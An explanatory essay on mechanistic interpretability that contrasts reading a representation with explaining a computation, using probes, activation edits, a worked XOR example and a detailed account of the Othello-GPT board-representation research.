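# Reading what a neural network represents and explaining how it computes with it

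## What is the difference between reading a representation and explaining a computation?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of values, called weights, which training sets through repeated small corrections. Nobody writes the finished program by hand, so the people who train a network do not know how it gets from an input to an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by studying the network's weights and its activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing an input.

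*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches to studying neural networks. Some researchers start with a concept they already have in mind and search the network's activations for a pattern that corresponds to it. Others take the network apart and try to work out what each part does. The two approaches produce different kinds of knowledge. Someone who finds that a network's activations carry the latitude of a city has read a representation. To explain the computation, they would have to say how the weights turned the city's name into a latitude and what the later layers do with it.

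### From tokens to a prediction

Most of the networks studied in this research are transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

Each token in the vocabulary has its own row in a table called the embedding matrix. The model first looks up this row, which becomes the starting activation at the token's position. The row holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one. The layers then run in order, and each one computes something from the current activation and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. The stream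 does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer adds stays there for later layers to read unless one of them cancels it.

Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. One kind, the attention head, moves information between positions. At each position, a head computes a score for that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to mix information from those positions. It then adds the mixture to the residual stream. One set of matrices determines which positions a head takes information from, and another determines what information it takes and how it writes that information to the residual stream, so researchers can study the two separately.

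The other component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a long list of values, applies a simple nonlinear function to each value, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to get the output it adds back to the stream. The nonlinear function's outputs are the MLP's neurons. In the original transformer, that function is max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

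After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. Since every component only ever added to the stream, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, can write the logits as a plain sum:

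logits = (embedding + all attention-head outputs + all MLP outputs) × output matrix

A researcher can therefore calculate how much any single head directly raised the score for "Paris" relative to "Rome". This calculation leaves out indirect effects, so a head that matters because it changes what a later head does may hardly show up in it.

Anyone with the weights can print every number in this process, but interpreting those numbers is hard.

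### Probes, interventions and circuits

The standard tool for reading activations is the probe, a small model that predicts a chosen property from them. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, saves the activations at one layer, labels each input with the property (say, whether a sentence is positive or negative) and fits the probe to the labels. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, w·h + b, where h is the activation. The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations. If the probe predicts well on inputs it was not fitted to, the property is decodable at that layer.

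A probe's good accuracy can still be misleading. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the property, as word frequency is with part of speech. A very flexible probe may also compute the property itself from other information in the activations. One check is to fit the same kind of probe to randomly assigned labels and see how far its accuracy drops, and another is to prefer simple probes. Neither removes a more basic limit, which is that the probe is separate from the network and no later layer has to compute the same weighted sum.

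Interventions address that limit. The researcher changes an activation partway through processing, lets the remaining layers run as usual, and compares the output with the original. Ablation removes a component or direction, for instance by setting it to zero. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction. Activation patching copies in a value from a different run. In a simple example from Sharkey and colleagues, the researcher saves the activations from "the capital of Italy is" and inserts them, one at a time, while the network processes "the capital of France is". If a swap moves the answer from Paris towards Rome, that activation matters for the difference between the two prompts. The researcher cannot use this experiment to find the activations that represent what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

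A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable piece of computation. In the best-known example, Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with two layers and no MLPs. If the text is A B C A B, a sensible next token is C. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C holds information about B. At the second B, a head in the second layer uses this information to find the position of C, copies C from there, and raises its logit. This account identifies the parts and what passes between them, and explains why the prediction follows. However, it describes a simplified model. Ordinary transformers have MLP layers throughout, and the same paper reports much less success in explaining those.

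### Three claims of rising strength

These tools support claims of different strength about a property:

1. The property is **decodable**: a probe can recover it from the activations.
2. The property is **causally used**: changing the information inside the network changes the output as the information would lead one to expect.
3. The **steps are known**: someone can say how the network produces the information and how later components turn it into an output.

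*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. Suppose a probe at some layer separates the prompts that a chatbot will refuse from those it will answer. Refusal is then decodable from that layer, but this doesn't show whether the layer computes it. If replacing the activation there makes the chatbot refuse more often, that is evidence of causal use for the prompts and edits that the researcher tried. By the paper's standard, the researcher still can't claim to have found the mechanism of refusal, or that the edit will work against new jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's refusals). The researcher still doesn't know how the model derives the signal from the words of the prompt or how it turns that signal into a refusal.

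A model may not use information at the layer where a probe can decode it. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied a transformer that had to infer its partner's level of expertise. A probe could read that level best at layer 8, but edits there had no causal effect. Edits began to have an effect only near layer 36.

Once researchers know that a network uses a representation, they still have to explain how. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into two steps. A researcher has to find out what operation a component performs, and then how the operations of several components depend on one another. The paper uses an example from neuroscience to show why disabling a component can give a misleading picture of what it does. When experimenters abruptly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing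 breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the region the song recovers. The sudden breakdown reflects the disturbance to downstream circuits as well as the region's own function. Similarly, when a researcher ablates an attention head in a transformer, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input, so the measured effect combines the head's own contribution with the later components' response to its absence.

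The word "representation" can cover one or both of the first two claims. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, use it only for patterns that can be reliably decoded and that change behaviour as expected when intervened on. In the looser sense, any pattern that carries information about something is a representation, though it may have no effect on what the network does.

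### One function, three rules

A network small enough to check by hand shows how the claims come apart. Let two inputs, x1 and x2, each be 0 or 1. The hidden layer holds three numbers:

h = (h1, h2, h3) = (x1, x2, x1 + x2)

The task is to output 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise, a function that logicians call exclusive or, or XOR. Here are three output rules that all do it:

- **Rule A:** max(0, h3) − 2·max(0, h3 − 1)
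- **Rule B:** max(0, h1 − h2) + max(0, h2 − h1)
- **Rule C:** h1 + h2 − 2·max(0, h1 + h2 − 1)

Rule A takes the sum already stored in h3 and subtracts 2 if the sum is at least 2. Rule B takes the absolute difference between the inputs. Rule C does the same arithmetic as Rule A, but it adds h1 and h2 itself instead of using h3.

A linear probe on the hidden layer with weights (1, 0, 0) recovers x1 without error on every input. It does so under all three rules, because the probe reads only the hidden vector, which is the same in each case. Its perfect score therefore doesn't show which rule the network applies to that vector.

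An edit provides more information. If we feed in x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, and then set h1 to 1 while leaving the other two numbers unchanged, Rules B and C now output 1, but Rule A still outputs 0 because it doesn't use h1. The table gives the four ordinary inputs followed by three edited cases.

| Hidden vector | Where it comes from | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | inputs 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
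| (0, 1, 1) | inputs 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1) | inputs 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 2) | inputs 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | inputs 0 and 0, h1 set to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | inputs 0 and 1, h1 set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0, 0) | inputs 0 and 0, h1 set to 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

So a probe can read x1 perfectly from a number that the output rule doesn't use. The output of Rule A still depends on x1, through h3. The edit shows only that this copy of x1 doesn't affect the output. Barez and colleagues similarly caution that if a real network behaves the same after some information is removed, it may be using a redundant copy.

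Rules B and C are harder to tell apart. They give the same output for every combination of h1 and h2 set to 0 or 1, and even when one of the two numbers is 0 or 1 and the other is anywhere in between. A researcher could therefore test Rule B with all of these edits and find every prediction correct, even though the network uses Rule C. The rules differ only at values that no input produces. With h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, Rule B gives 2 and Rule C gives 0; with both numbers at 0.5, Rule B gives 0 and Rule C gives 1. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available tests cannot tell apart, and Rules B and C are in the same class when the only tests are edits to 0 and 1.

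Trying unusual values can distinguish the two candidates here because both are written down and it is easy to calculate where they differ. In a trained network, someone first has to think of the rival explanation. Unusual activations can also trigger behaviour that the network never shows on real inputs, in which case it is unclear what the result implies about normal operation.

The ambiguity also appears in networks that weren't designed to have it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then searched it exhaustively. They found 85 different subnetworks that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They also wrote down two candidate algorithms and looked for each inside the network, and both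 got a perfect score on the intervention test. Larger networks had more such explanations. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, so richer training may reduce the ambiguity. The same exhaustive search isn't feasible on a language model, so we don't know how bad the problem is at that scale.

How much this matters is also debatable. Méloux and colleagues accept that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so, and Rules B and C are interchangeable for the four possible inputs. But someone who wants to know what the network would do in a state outside the tested range cannot treat the two rules as interchangeable.

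A successful probe does not show that a network uses the property it decodes, and successful edits do not show how the network computes with that property. The thesis to test against evidence from trained networks is that researchers can often show that a property is decodable, but can much less often give the steps that produce and use it. A good first case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers have read the state of the board from its activations, although the board never appears in its input.

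## How was a game board found inside Othello-GPT?

Othello is a two-player game played on an eight-by-eight board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four central squares, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then flips all the discs caught this way to their own colour. A player with no legal move misses the turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins.

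A player needs to know the colour of every disc on the board to tell which moves are legal, and the colours keep changing. In the sample opening in the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, the square D4 starts with a white disc. Black plays C4, which flips the disc to black, and White replies with C3, which flips it back to white. The written record of this opening is only "C4, C3", so anyone who has only the record must work out the flips.

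Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer only on such records and called it Othello-GPT. It has eight layers with eight attention heads each, and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, put its size at 25.3 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre. The embeddings started as random numbers, so they held no information about which squares are neighbours, or even that the tokens stand for squares.

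The network learned to predict the next move by training on 20 million games in which a program picked every move at random from the legal ones. The games contained no strategy to learn, so the best possible prediction spreads the probability over all the legal moves.

On games outside the training data, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether the network had just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on data that left out every game beginning with one of the four possible first moves, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still just 0.02%. The top prediction is a fairly lenient measure, though. Cao and colleagues found that the probability the network gives to illegal moves grows during the game and reaches about 7% near the end.

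### Probing for black, white and empty

Memorisation can't explain this performance, but a large collection of rules of thumb about move sequences might. Li and colleagues therefore looked for a representation of the board inside the network. For each of the 64 squares, they fitted a probe that reads the activation after some number of moves and classifies the square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

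Linear probes did badly, with an error of about 20% at the best layer, compared with about 27% for similar probes on an untrained network. Non-linear probes, small networks with one hidden layer, did far better, with an error of 1.7% after the seventh layer. Training must have added something that these probes could read, because the same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time on the untrained network. That network's activations also carry traces of the moves, so a probe flexible enough to work out the board from those traces alone should have done well there too.

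The next step was to test whether the network uses this information. Li and colleagues chose a square, decided what it should hold instead, and changed the activation until the probe reported the altered board. They did this by gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections that also trains a network's weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the activation x changes:

x ← x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

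In this formula, p(x) is the probe's output, B′ is the altered board, L measures the difference between them, and α sets the size of each step. Editing a single layer was not enough, because later layers also use information that the edit did not change. In one example, the next layer changed the edited disc back to its old colour. The edits worked best when the researchers started at the fourth layer and repeated them at every layer after it.

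If the altered board had N legal moves, the researchers took the network's top N predictions and counted as errors both the illegal moves in that list and the legal moves missing from it. Each wrong prediction therefore counted twice, because it took the place of a legal move. On 1,000 positions from legal play, the average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is more convincing because no sequence of moves in the training data could have led to those boards.

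Li and colleagues also edited the squares of a position one at a time to see which ones affected the network's top move. The squares that did were almost always the ones that made the move legal, such as those holding the opponent's discs in the line and the player's own disc at the far end.

### From black and white to mine and yours

These results were puzzling because the network used the board, but a weighted sum of its activations could not recover it. Much of interpretability relies on the expectation that networks store properties as directions, since each layer begins by multiplying the residual stream by matrices and can extract weighted sums directly. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* reports that Chris Olah and Martin Wattenberg had disagreed about this case. Olah predicted that the non-linear probe was doing computation on top of a simpler,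 linear code. Wattenberg, a co-author of the original Othello-GPT paper, thought the code really was non-linear.

The clue came from a single neuron in one of the later layers. On odd-numbered moves, it was active when D1 was white and E2 was black. On even-numbered moves, it was active when D1 was black and E2 was white. Black usually makes the odd-numbered moves and White the even-numbered ones, so in both cases D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds a disc belonging to the player about to move.

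Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled every square relative to the player to move. A disc is "mine" if it has that player's colour and "yours" if it has the other colour. The accuracy of their linear probes rose from about 75% with the old labels to 99.6% at the best layer with the new ones.

The sample opening shows how the two sets of labels differ:

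| Position | Player to move | D4 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Black | white, "yours" | white, "yours" |
| After Black's C4 | White | black, "yours" | white, "mine" |
| After White's C3 | Black | white, "yours" | white, "yours" |

The disc on D4 changes colour twice but is "yours" throughout, while the disc on E5 never changes colour but switches label with every move. These labels suit the network, though a spectator would find them clumsy. The network has to predict Black's moves and White's moves with the same weights, and with "mine" and "yours" one rule covers both players: a move is legal if a line runs from the empty square through one or more of your discs to one of mine. If the discs were labelled black and white, the network would need two versions of the rule and a way to switch between them.

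Algebra shows why a linear probe failed on the old labels. Let s be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when s × t = +1. This is the exclusive-or function again, and no weighted sum of s and t can compute it. A probe with a hidden layer can compute it, and Nanda guesses that the non-linear probes had learned to do this.

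The linear probe's score of 75% also fits this account, because the probe could still distinguish empty squares from occupied ones. About 53% of the squares in the data are empty, and guessing the colour of the other 47% at random would be right half the time, for an overall accuracy of about 76%.

Nanda and colleagues compare the mine/yours probe's 99.6% accuracy with about 35% for a linear probe on an untrained network, which is too low a baseline. Always answering "empty" easily beats 35%, and choosing each square's most common state at that point in the game scores 62%. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes a stricter test, which measures how well simple facts about the input already predict the property, and then how much of the remaining gap the probe closes. For Othello, one such prediction is the board that would result if discs never turned over, which anyone can read from the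 list of moves. Every move turns over at least one disc, so that board soon has discs of the wrong colour. The mine/yours probe gets only about one square wrong in every four boards, so the network's activations carry the results of the flips as well as which squares the players have used.

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own eight-layer network and got nearly the same numbers, about 75% with the old labels and 99.5% with the new.

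### Editing the board by adding a vector

The new labels also made the edits much simpler. A linear probe has a direction w for each combination of a square and a state, such as "F5 is mine". To change what the network represents at F5, Nanda and colleagues just add that direction to the residual stream:

x′ = x + α · w

The number α sets the strength of the push, which the researchers applied at every layer. They counted errors the same way as Li and colleagues, using 1,000 test cases. They also tried erasing a disc, which Li and colleagues had not done.

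| Study | Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Flip a disc, position from legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues | Flip a disc, unreachable position | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Each wrong prediction counts as two errors, so 0.10 errors means about one wrong move in every twenty positions, and 0.02 means about one in a hundred. The gradient method left 0.11 errors on the erasing test.

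This is about as strong as evidence of causal use gets. The edit is a single addition whose meaning the researchers fixed in advance, and the network's whole list of predicted moves changes to fit the new board. There is also much less reason to suspect that the method created the effect. The original edits used gradient descent, which can push activations into states quite unlike anything the network normally produces, and Nanda was wary of them for that reason.

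But the edits don't show how eight layers turn a list of moves into a board with all the flips in the right places, or how later layers find the lines that make a move legal. The network can't update the board one move at a time, as a programmer would, because it has only eight layers for a game of up to 60 moves. The edits also don't show exactly where the network uses the board, because they change every layer at once.

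Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time. Editing the middle layers changed the predicted moves, mostly earlier in the game, but editing the last two layers had no effect, even though the probes were most accurate there. They also trained networks with only one layer. The smallest of these still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of the large one. Yet editing the board in the one-layer networks did not change their moves, so they must have predicted moves without relying on the board the probes read.

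### Other networks and other rules

All of this work used one small network design and one game, which leaves open how far the finding extends. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, which have about seven billion parameters each, on Othello games. With the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard then fitted linear maps from one model's activations to another's. When they fitted the maps on matched positions, the average similarities for the random games were between 74% and 93%.

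They regard this as stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes, but it is weaker in at least two ways. Two models' activations could match because both keep track of the move number or the last few moves, and the study includes no edits that would single out the board. The comparison also used models trained on only 20,000 games, which still predicted illegal moves between 24% and 38% of the time. The study shows that very different transformers can learn to predict legal moves, but it gives much less evidence about whether they do it with the same kind of board.

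In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) kept the original network design and changed the game. In one variant, only the two outermost discs in a captured line turn over. In another, captured discs disappear from the board, and a player may move to any square next to one of their own discs. Linear probes with the labels mine, yours and empty worked for each game. They also trained networks on a mixture of standard Othello and one variant, and found that directions from the standard game's probe could edit the network's representation of the board in the variant nearly as well as the variant's own directions. This held even for the game with disappearing discs, where the two sets of directions were only moderately similar.

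A third experiment scrambled the names of the squares, so that the same game produced a completely different list of tokens. In a network trained on both sets of names, the board directions for the two versions looked unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. But a single rotation of the activation space raised the similarity to 0.98, while the best rotation for random directions reached only 0.68.

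Chawla and colleagues then estimated one such rotation for the whole residual stream. They gave the network a game in the standard notation and applied the rotation partway through. The network's output became a nearly perfect prediction for the same game in the scrambled notation, and this worked at every layer but the last. The internal board therefore depends on the structure of the game, which the two notations share, rather than on how the moves are written down.

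### Choosing what to look for

The linear probes of 2022 failed because their labels described the wrong property. The activations contained the information in a form that a weighted sum could read. So when a probe fails, it is risky to conclude that the network lacks the information, or even that it stores the information in a complicated way. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

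They illustrate this with an imaginary network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between them. A researcher looking for distance would call this a non-linear representation. But Newton's law uses the squared distance, and a researcher who looked for that would find a linear one.

Nanda and colleagues could also read from the network which discs the latest move had flipped. When they subtracted the direction for a flipped disc, the predicted moves changed roughly as they should, and errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. Cao and colleagues fitted linear probes that separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish the reasons a move is illegal, such as the square already being occupied. They have not yet tested whether the network uses information about why a move is illegal.

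Even the mine/yours probe may miss some of the structure. It has 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares, and nothing in it reflects the fact that "mine" means the same thing on every square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that does. It learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state, which all the squares share. A linear map turns the activation into a matrix B, and the score for a given state on a given square is:

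score = rᵀ B f

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 58% as many parameters as the ordinary one. When Lee and colleagues compressed the ordinary probe to the same size by a standard method, its accuracy dropped to 85%, so the saving comes from the division into squares and states and not just from redundancy. The probe had no information about the board's layout, but about 60% of the squares with the most similar vectors were neighbours. Edits based on the probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once.

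Lee and colleagues could design this probe because they already knew that an Othello position consists of colours on squares. They note that the method needs such knowledge in advance, and they do not claim that the network itself represents squares and colours separately.

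## How does Othello-GPT compute the board and choose legal moves?

The probes and edits don't explain how Othello-GPT turns a list of moves into a board, or how it then turns the board into a set of legal moves. For the first step, researchers can explain how the network tracks which squares are empty. They have only a rough account of how it tracks the discs' colours, plus a few worked examples of how it flips discs. For the second step, they have matched hundreds of neurons to the patterns that make a move legal, but removing those neurons usually changes the predictions only a little.

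### Finding the empty squares

Empty squares are easy to identify. Each token stands for one square and a disc never leaves the board, so a square outside the centre is empty until its token appears in the move list. First-layer attention heads can collect the earlier tokens and pass them on.

Nanda and colleagues checked this in the weights. They took the embedding E(m) of each move m and multiplied it by the two matrices that determine what a head h copies and how it writes the result to the residual stream:

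played(m) = E(m) × V_h × O_h

On a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction), the similarity between this vector and the probe's direction for "this square is empty" averaged −0.86 over the 60 squares. So when a head copies a move, it writes almost the reverse of "empty" for that square. A probe that only separates empty squares from occupied ones is 76.8% accurate before the first layer and 98.9% accurate right after that layer's attention heads run.

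Many heads also specialise by player. Some take information only from the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others only from the opponent's moves. Both kinds do this by reading every second position in the move list. This gives each disc a starting label, "mine" or "yours", according to who played it.

Reading every second position in the move list shouldn't work after a player has missed a turn, because the list doesn't mark passes. But Garg found that the network predicted a legal move in 98.67% of board positions after a pass, compared with 99.94% overall. This may be partly because a guess is more likely to be legal late in the game. The alternating heads alone don't explain how the network predicts legal moves after a pass.

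### Why the network cannot replay the game

The network can't replay a long game move by move because it has only eight layers, and an attention head in a given layer can read only what earlier positions held when they entered that layer, not what later layers added to them.

Suppose the network computed each board from the finished board one move earlier, and let b(t) be the number of layers it needs to finish the board after move t. Then

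b(t) ≥ b(t − 1) + 1

and a 60-move game would need about 60 layers. Othello-GPT must instead work on the boards for all positions at the same time, using information from earlier positions whose boards are still incomplete. That rules out a single component that does all the flipping. To tell which discs a move captures, such a component would need to know who owned them beforehand, which depends on its own results for earlier moves.

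It was therefore surprising that Nanda and colleagues could use probes to read from the network which discs the latest move had flipped. The probes' F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.75 after the first layer, 0.95 after the fourth and 0.97 after the sixth. A move-by-move procedure would use these flips to get from one board to the next, but the network can't run that procedure from start to finish, so it must use the information in some other way.

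### Copying colours from earlier moves

One possible use is to help later positions copy the right colours. Most discs keep their colour from one move to the next, so the board a move or two ago is a good first guess at the current board.

He, Ge and colleagues found this kind of copying in a much smaller Othello network, with six layers and 1.2 million parameters (*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). They used sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to express each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. They then calculated how much each earlier feature contributed to a later one.

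In one game, just after White made the eighth move, a feature in the third layer's attention output described six squares near the new disc. Its largest contributions came from three positions. The position of White's previous move supplied a white disc, the position of Black's move supplied three black discs, and the current position supplied a disc that White had just flipped. One attention head carried the information from White's positions and another from Black's.

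This division between heads makes sense because the labels depend on whose turn it is. A disc that is "mine" at move 6, when White plays, is still "mine" at move 8, when White plays again, so a head that reads the same player's moves can copy the label unchanged. At move 7, when Black plays, every label is reversed, so a head that reads the opponent's moves has to swap them. He et al. stress that they analysed particular inputs and do not claim a general account of the network. Even in this example, the three largest contributions made up only a small part of the feature's activation, though most of the rest came from features with similar meanings.

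A 2025 bachelor's thesis tested the copying idea more broadly in an eight-layer Othello-GPT. The weights that heads gave to earlier positions hardly varied from game to game and usually fell with distance. The heads seemed to compute a weighted average of each disc's past colours, with extra weight on positions where the disc had just flipped. This average can correct mistakes as well as copy. In one game, the second layer began with the disc on D3 wrongly marked as the opponent's, and its heads changed the label to "mine", apparently because they had picked up a flip from three moves earlier.

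To measure how much this account explained, the student reduced the activations to a few directions (mine, yours, flipped and the overall average) and ran the attention layers on the result. Over 64,000 games, the resulting colours matched those from the complete activations 82% of the time, and up to 97% for some combinations of layer, move number and region of the board. The flipped direction alone gave a 77% match, which suggests that much of the copying relies on the record of flips. However, there are only two colours, so 82% leaves a good deal unexplained, and the student called the account a rough approximation.

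### Working out which discs flip

No earlier position contains the flips made by the latest move, so the model can't copy them. The MLPs seem to do most of the computation for these flips.

He et al. traced one flip to the second layer's MLP. White, Black and White had played three consecutive moves on one line, so the black disc in the middle turned white. The first layer's attention heads combined information about the three moves and who had made them. A feature in the second layer's MLP became active only when all three moves were present, and marked the middle disc as White's.

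The most detailed account of a single rule is *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study of four squares in a line: A4 on the edge of the board, then B4, C4 and D4. It began with a position in which the probe could not tell whether C4 was "mine" or "theirs" after the first layer but read it correctly as "theirs" after the second. The second layer's MLP had made most of the difference, and one of its neurons, number 421, had made the largest contribution. When this neuron is active, it writes "not mine" for B4, C4 and D4 together. It implements this rule:

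if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs"

The rule doesn't have to check D4, which is a central square and so always has a disc.

Neuron 421 receives a positive signal when A4 is the latest move, partly from the token itself and partly from a first-layer neuron that detects A4. It also depends on a check that B4 was played earlier. Another first-layer neuron, number 377, activates when A4 is played and switches neuron 421 off, unless B4 was played earlier. In that case, three attention heads carry a strong negative signal from the B4 move to neuron 377, which silences it and allows neuron 421 to activate. The case study did not trace the corresponding check on C4.

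This explains the mechanism down to individual heads and neurons, but the mechanism only approximates the rules of Othello. A disc on A4 may capture along the edge or a diagonal without flipping any discs on the line through B4. In 13 of the 50 games examined, B4 or C4 did not become "theirs" when a player took A4. In six of these, one of the squares was empty, and neuron 421 correctly stayed off. In the other seven, both squares were occupied but at least one was "mine", and the neuron was active anyway, pushing the model's representation of the board in the wrong direction.

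The network still got the affected squares right in all seven games. In one game, the probe read the square correctly by the end of the second layer, which contains neuron 421, so other signals had already outweighed the neuron. In the other six, later layers corrected the error, by the end of the fourth layer in four games and the fifth in two. The case study did not identify the components responsible.

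The rule also explains only a modest share of the original example. Neuron 421 supplied about 37% of the change in C4's label, and about 60% of the neuron's activation came from the signal that A4 had just been played. Their product is roughly 22%, within the case study's estimate of 20–25%. Two other neurons that also push several squares in the line supplied another 30% of the MLP's direct contribution.

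If the network has many such neurons, keeping the right ones and disabling the rest should reproduce its flips. The bachelor's thesis tested this. Each candidate rule specified a disc at one end of a line, a direction, and the number of discs to flip, from one to six. The student matched neurons to rules by their average activation over 10,000 games. For each move, the student worked out which rules applied and replaced the activation of every neuron not matched to one of them with that neuron's average.

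The prediction failed. The remaining neurons reproduced the network's flips no better than when all the neurons were set to their averages, except in later layers, where the matching had left many neurons untouched. The student rejected this account of flipping and took the result as mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out readable rules.

The failure is stronger evidence against those particular rules than against rules in general. The A4 rule doesn't fit the template, since it ignores the colours of B4 and C4, and the loose matching may have put many neurons under the wrong rule. The student had also checked the code thoroughly on only one example. Still, the thesis had found neurons whose weights looked exactly like flip rules, and those weights were not enough to predict how the neurons would perform on their own.

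Later work found much the same difficulty with flips. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained a six-layer network on six-by-six Othello and replaced its MLPs with transcoders, models that reproduce an MLP's output from its input using a small number of active features. Zhang then used about 700 yes-or-no descriptions of the game to try to predict when each feature was active. In the first layer, simple combinations of these descriptions predicted 58.1% of the features with an F1 above 0.99. The share fell to 16.7% in the second layer and 1.8% in the last.

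The features that fitted best were often simple, such as one that was active only until a player took either of two particular squares. In the fifth layer, most of the features that Zhang could not interpret appeared to compute the directions and positions of flips. Poor transcoders can't be the main reason some features could not be interpreted, because the network kept an accuracy of at least 99.3% when transcoders replaced its MLPs, against 99.62% originally. Zhang attributes much of the problem to missing descriptions, so the features may follow rules that nobody has described.

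### Matching neurons to legal moves

Once the network has computed the board state, it can decide whether a move is legal using much less of the game's history. It has to find a straight line that runs from an empty square through one to six of the opponent's discs to one of the player's own. An eight-by-eight board has 1,036 such patterns: 336 along rows, 336 along columns and 364 along diagonals.

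In 2024, a group of researchers searched for neurons that detect these patterns. They counted a neuron as "on" when its activation passed a threshold and checked this against 60,000 boards. They found 610 neurons with an F1 above 0.99, each detecting a set of patterns for one move. Those in the fifth, sixth and seventh layers covered 75% of the 1,036 patterns. Accepting any neuron with an F1 above 0.9 raised the coverage to 91%. The 1,036 patterns include 76 lines that start on a central square, where nobody can ever move, so coverage of the patterns that occur is probably a little higher.

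These neurons match the rules of Othello much better than the A4 neuron does. But when the researchers ablated pattern neurons in the fourth to seventh layers, the probability of the corresponding move fell by only 1.5 percentage points on average. With ten legal moves, each should get about 10%, so the effect is noticeable but far too small to make the network treat the move as illegal.

Pattern neurons in the last layer had the opposite effect. Ablating them raised the move's probability by 15 percentage points on average, so they normally lower it. The researchers suspected that this comes from training on random games, where all legal moves are equally likely. A move that is legal along three lines might otherwise receive too much probability, and the last layer could even out the probabilities.

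Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts its neuron's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the state of the squares, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced the well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the same neurons.

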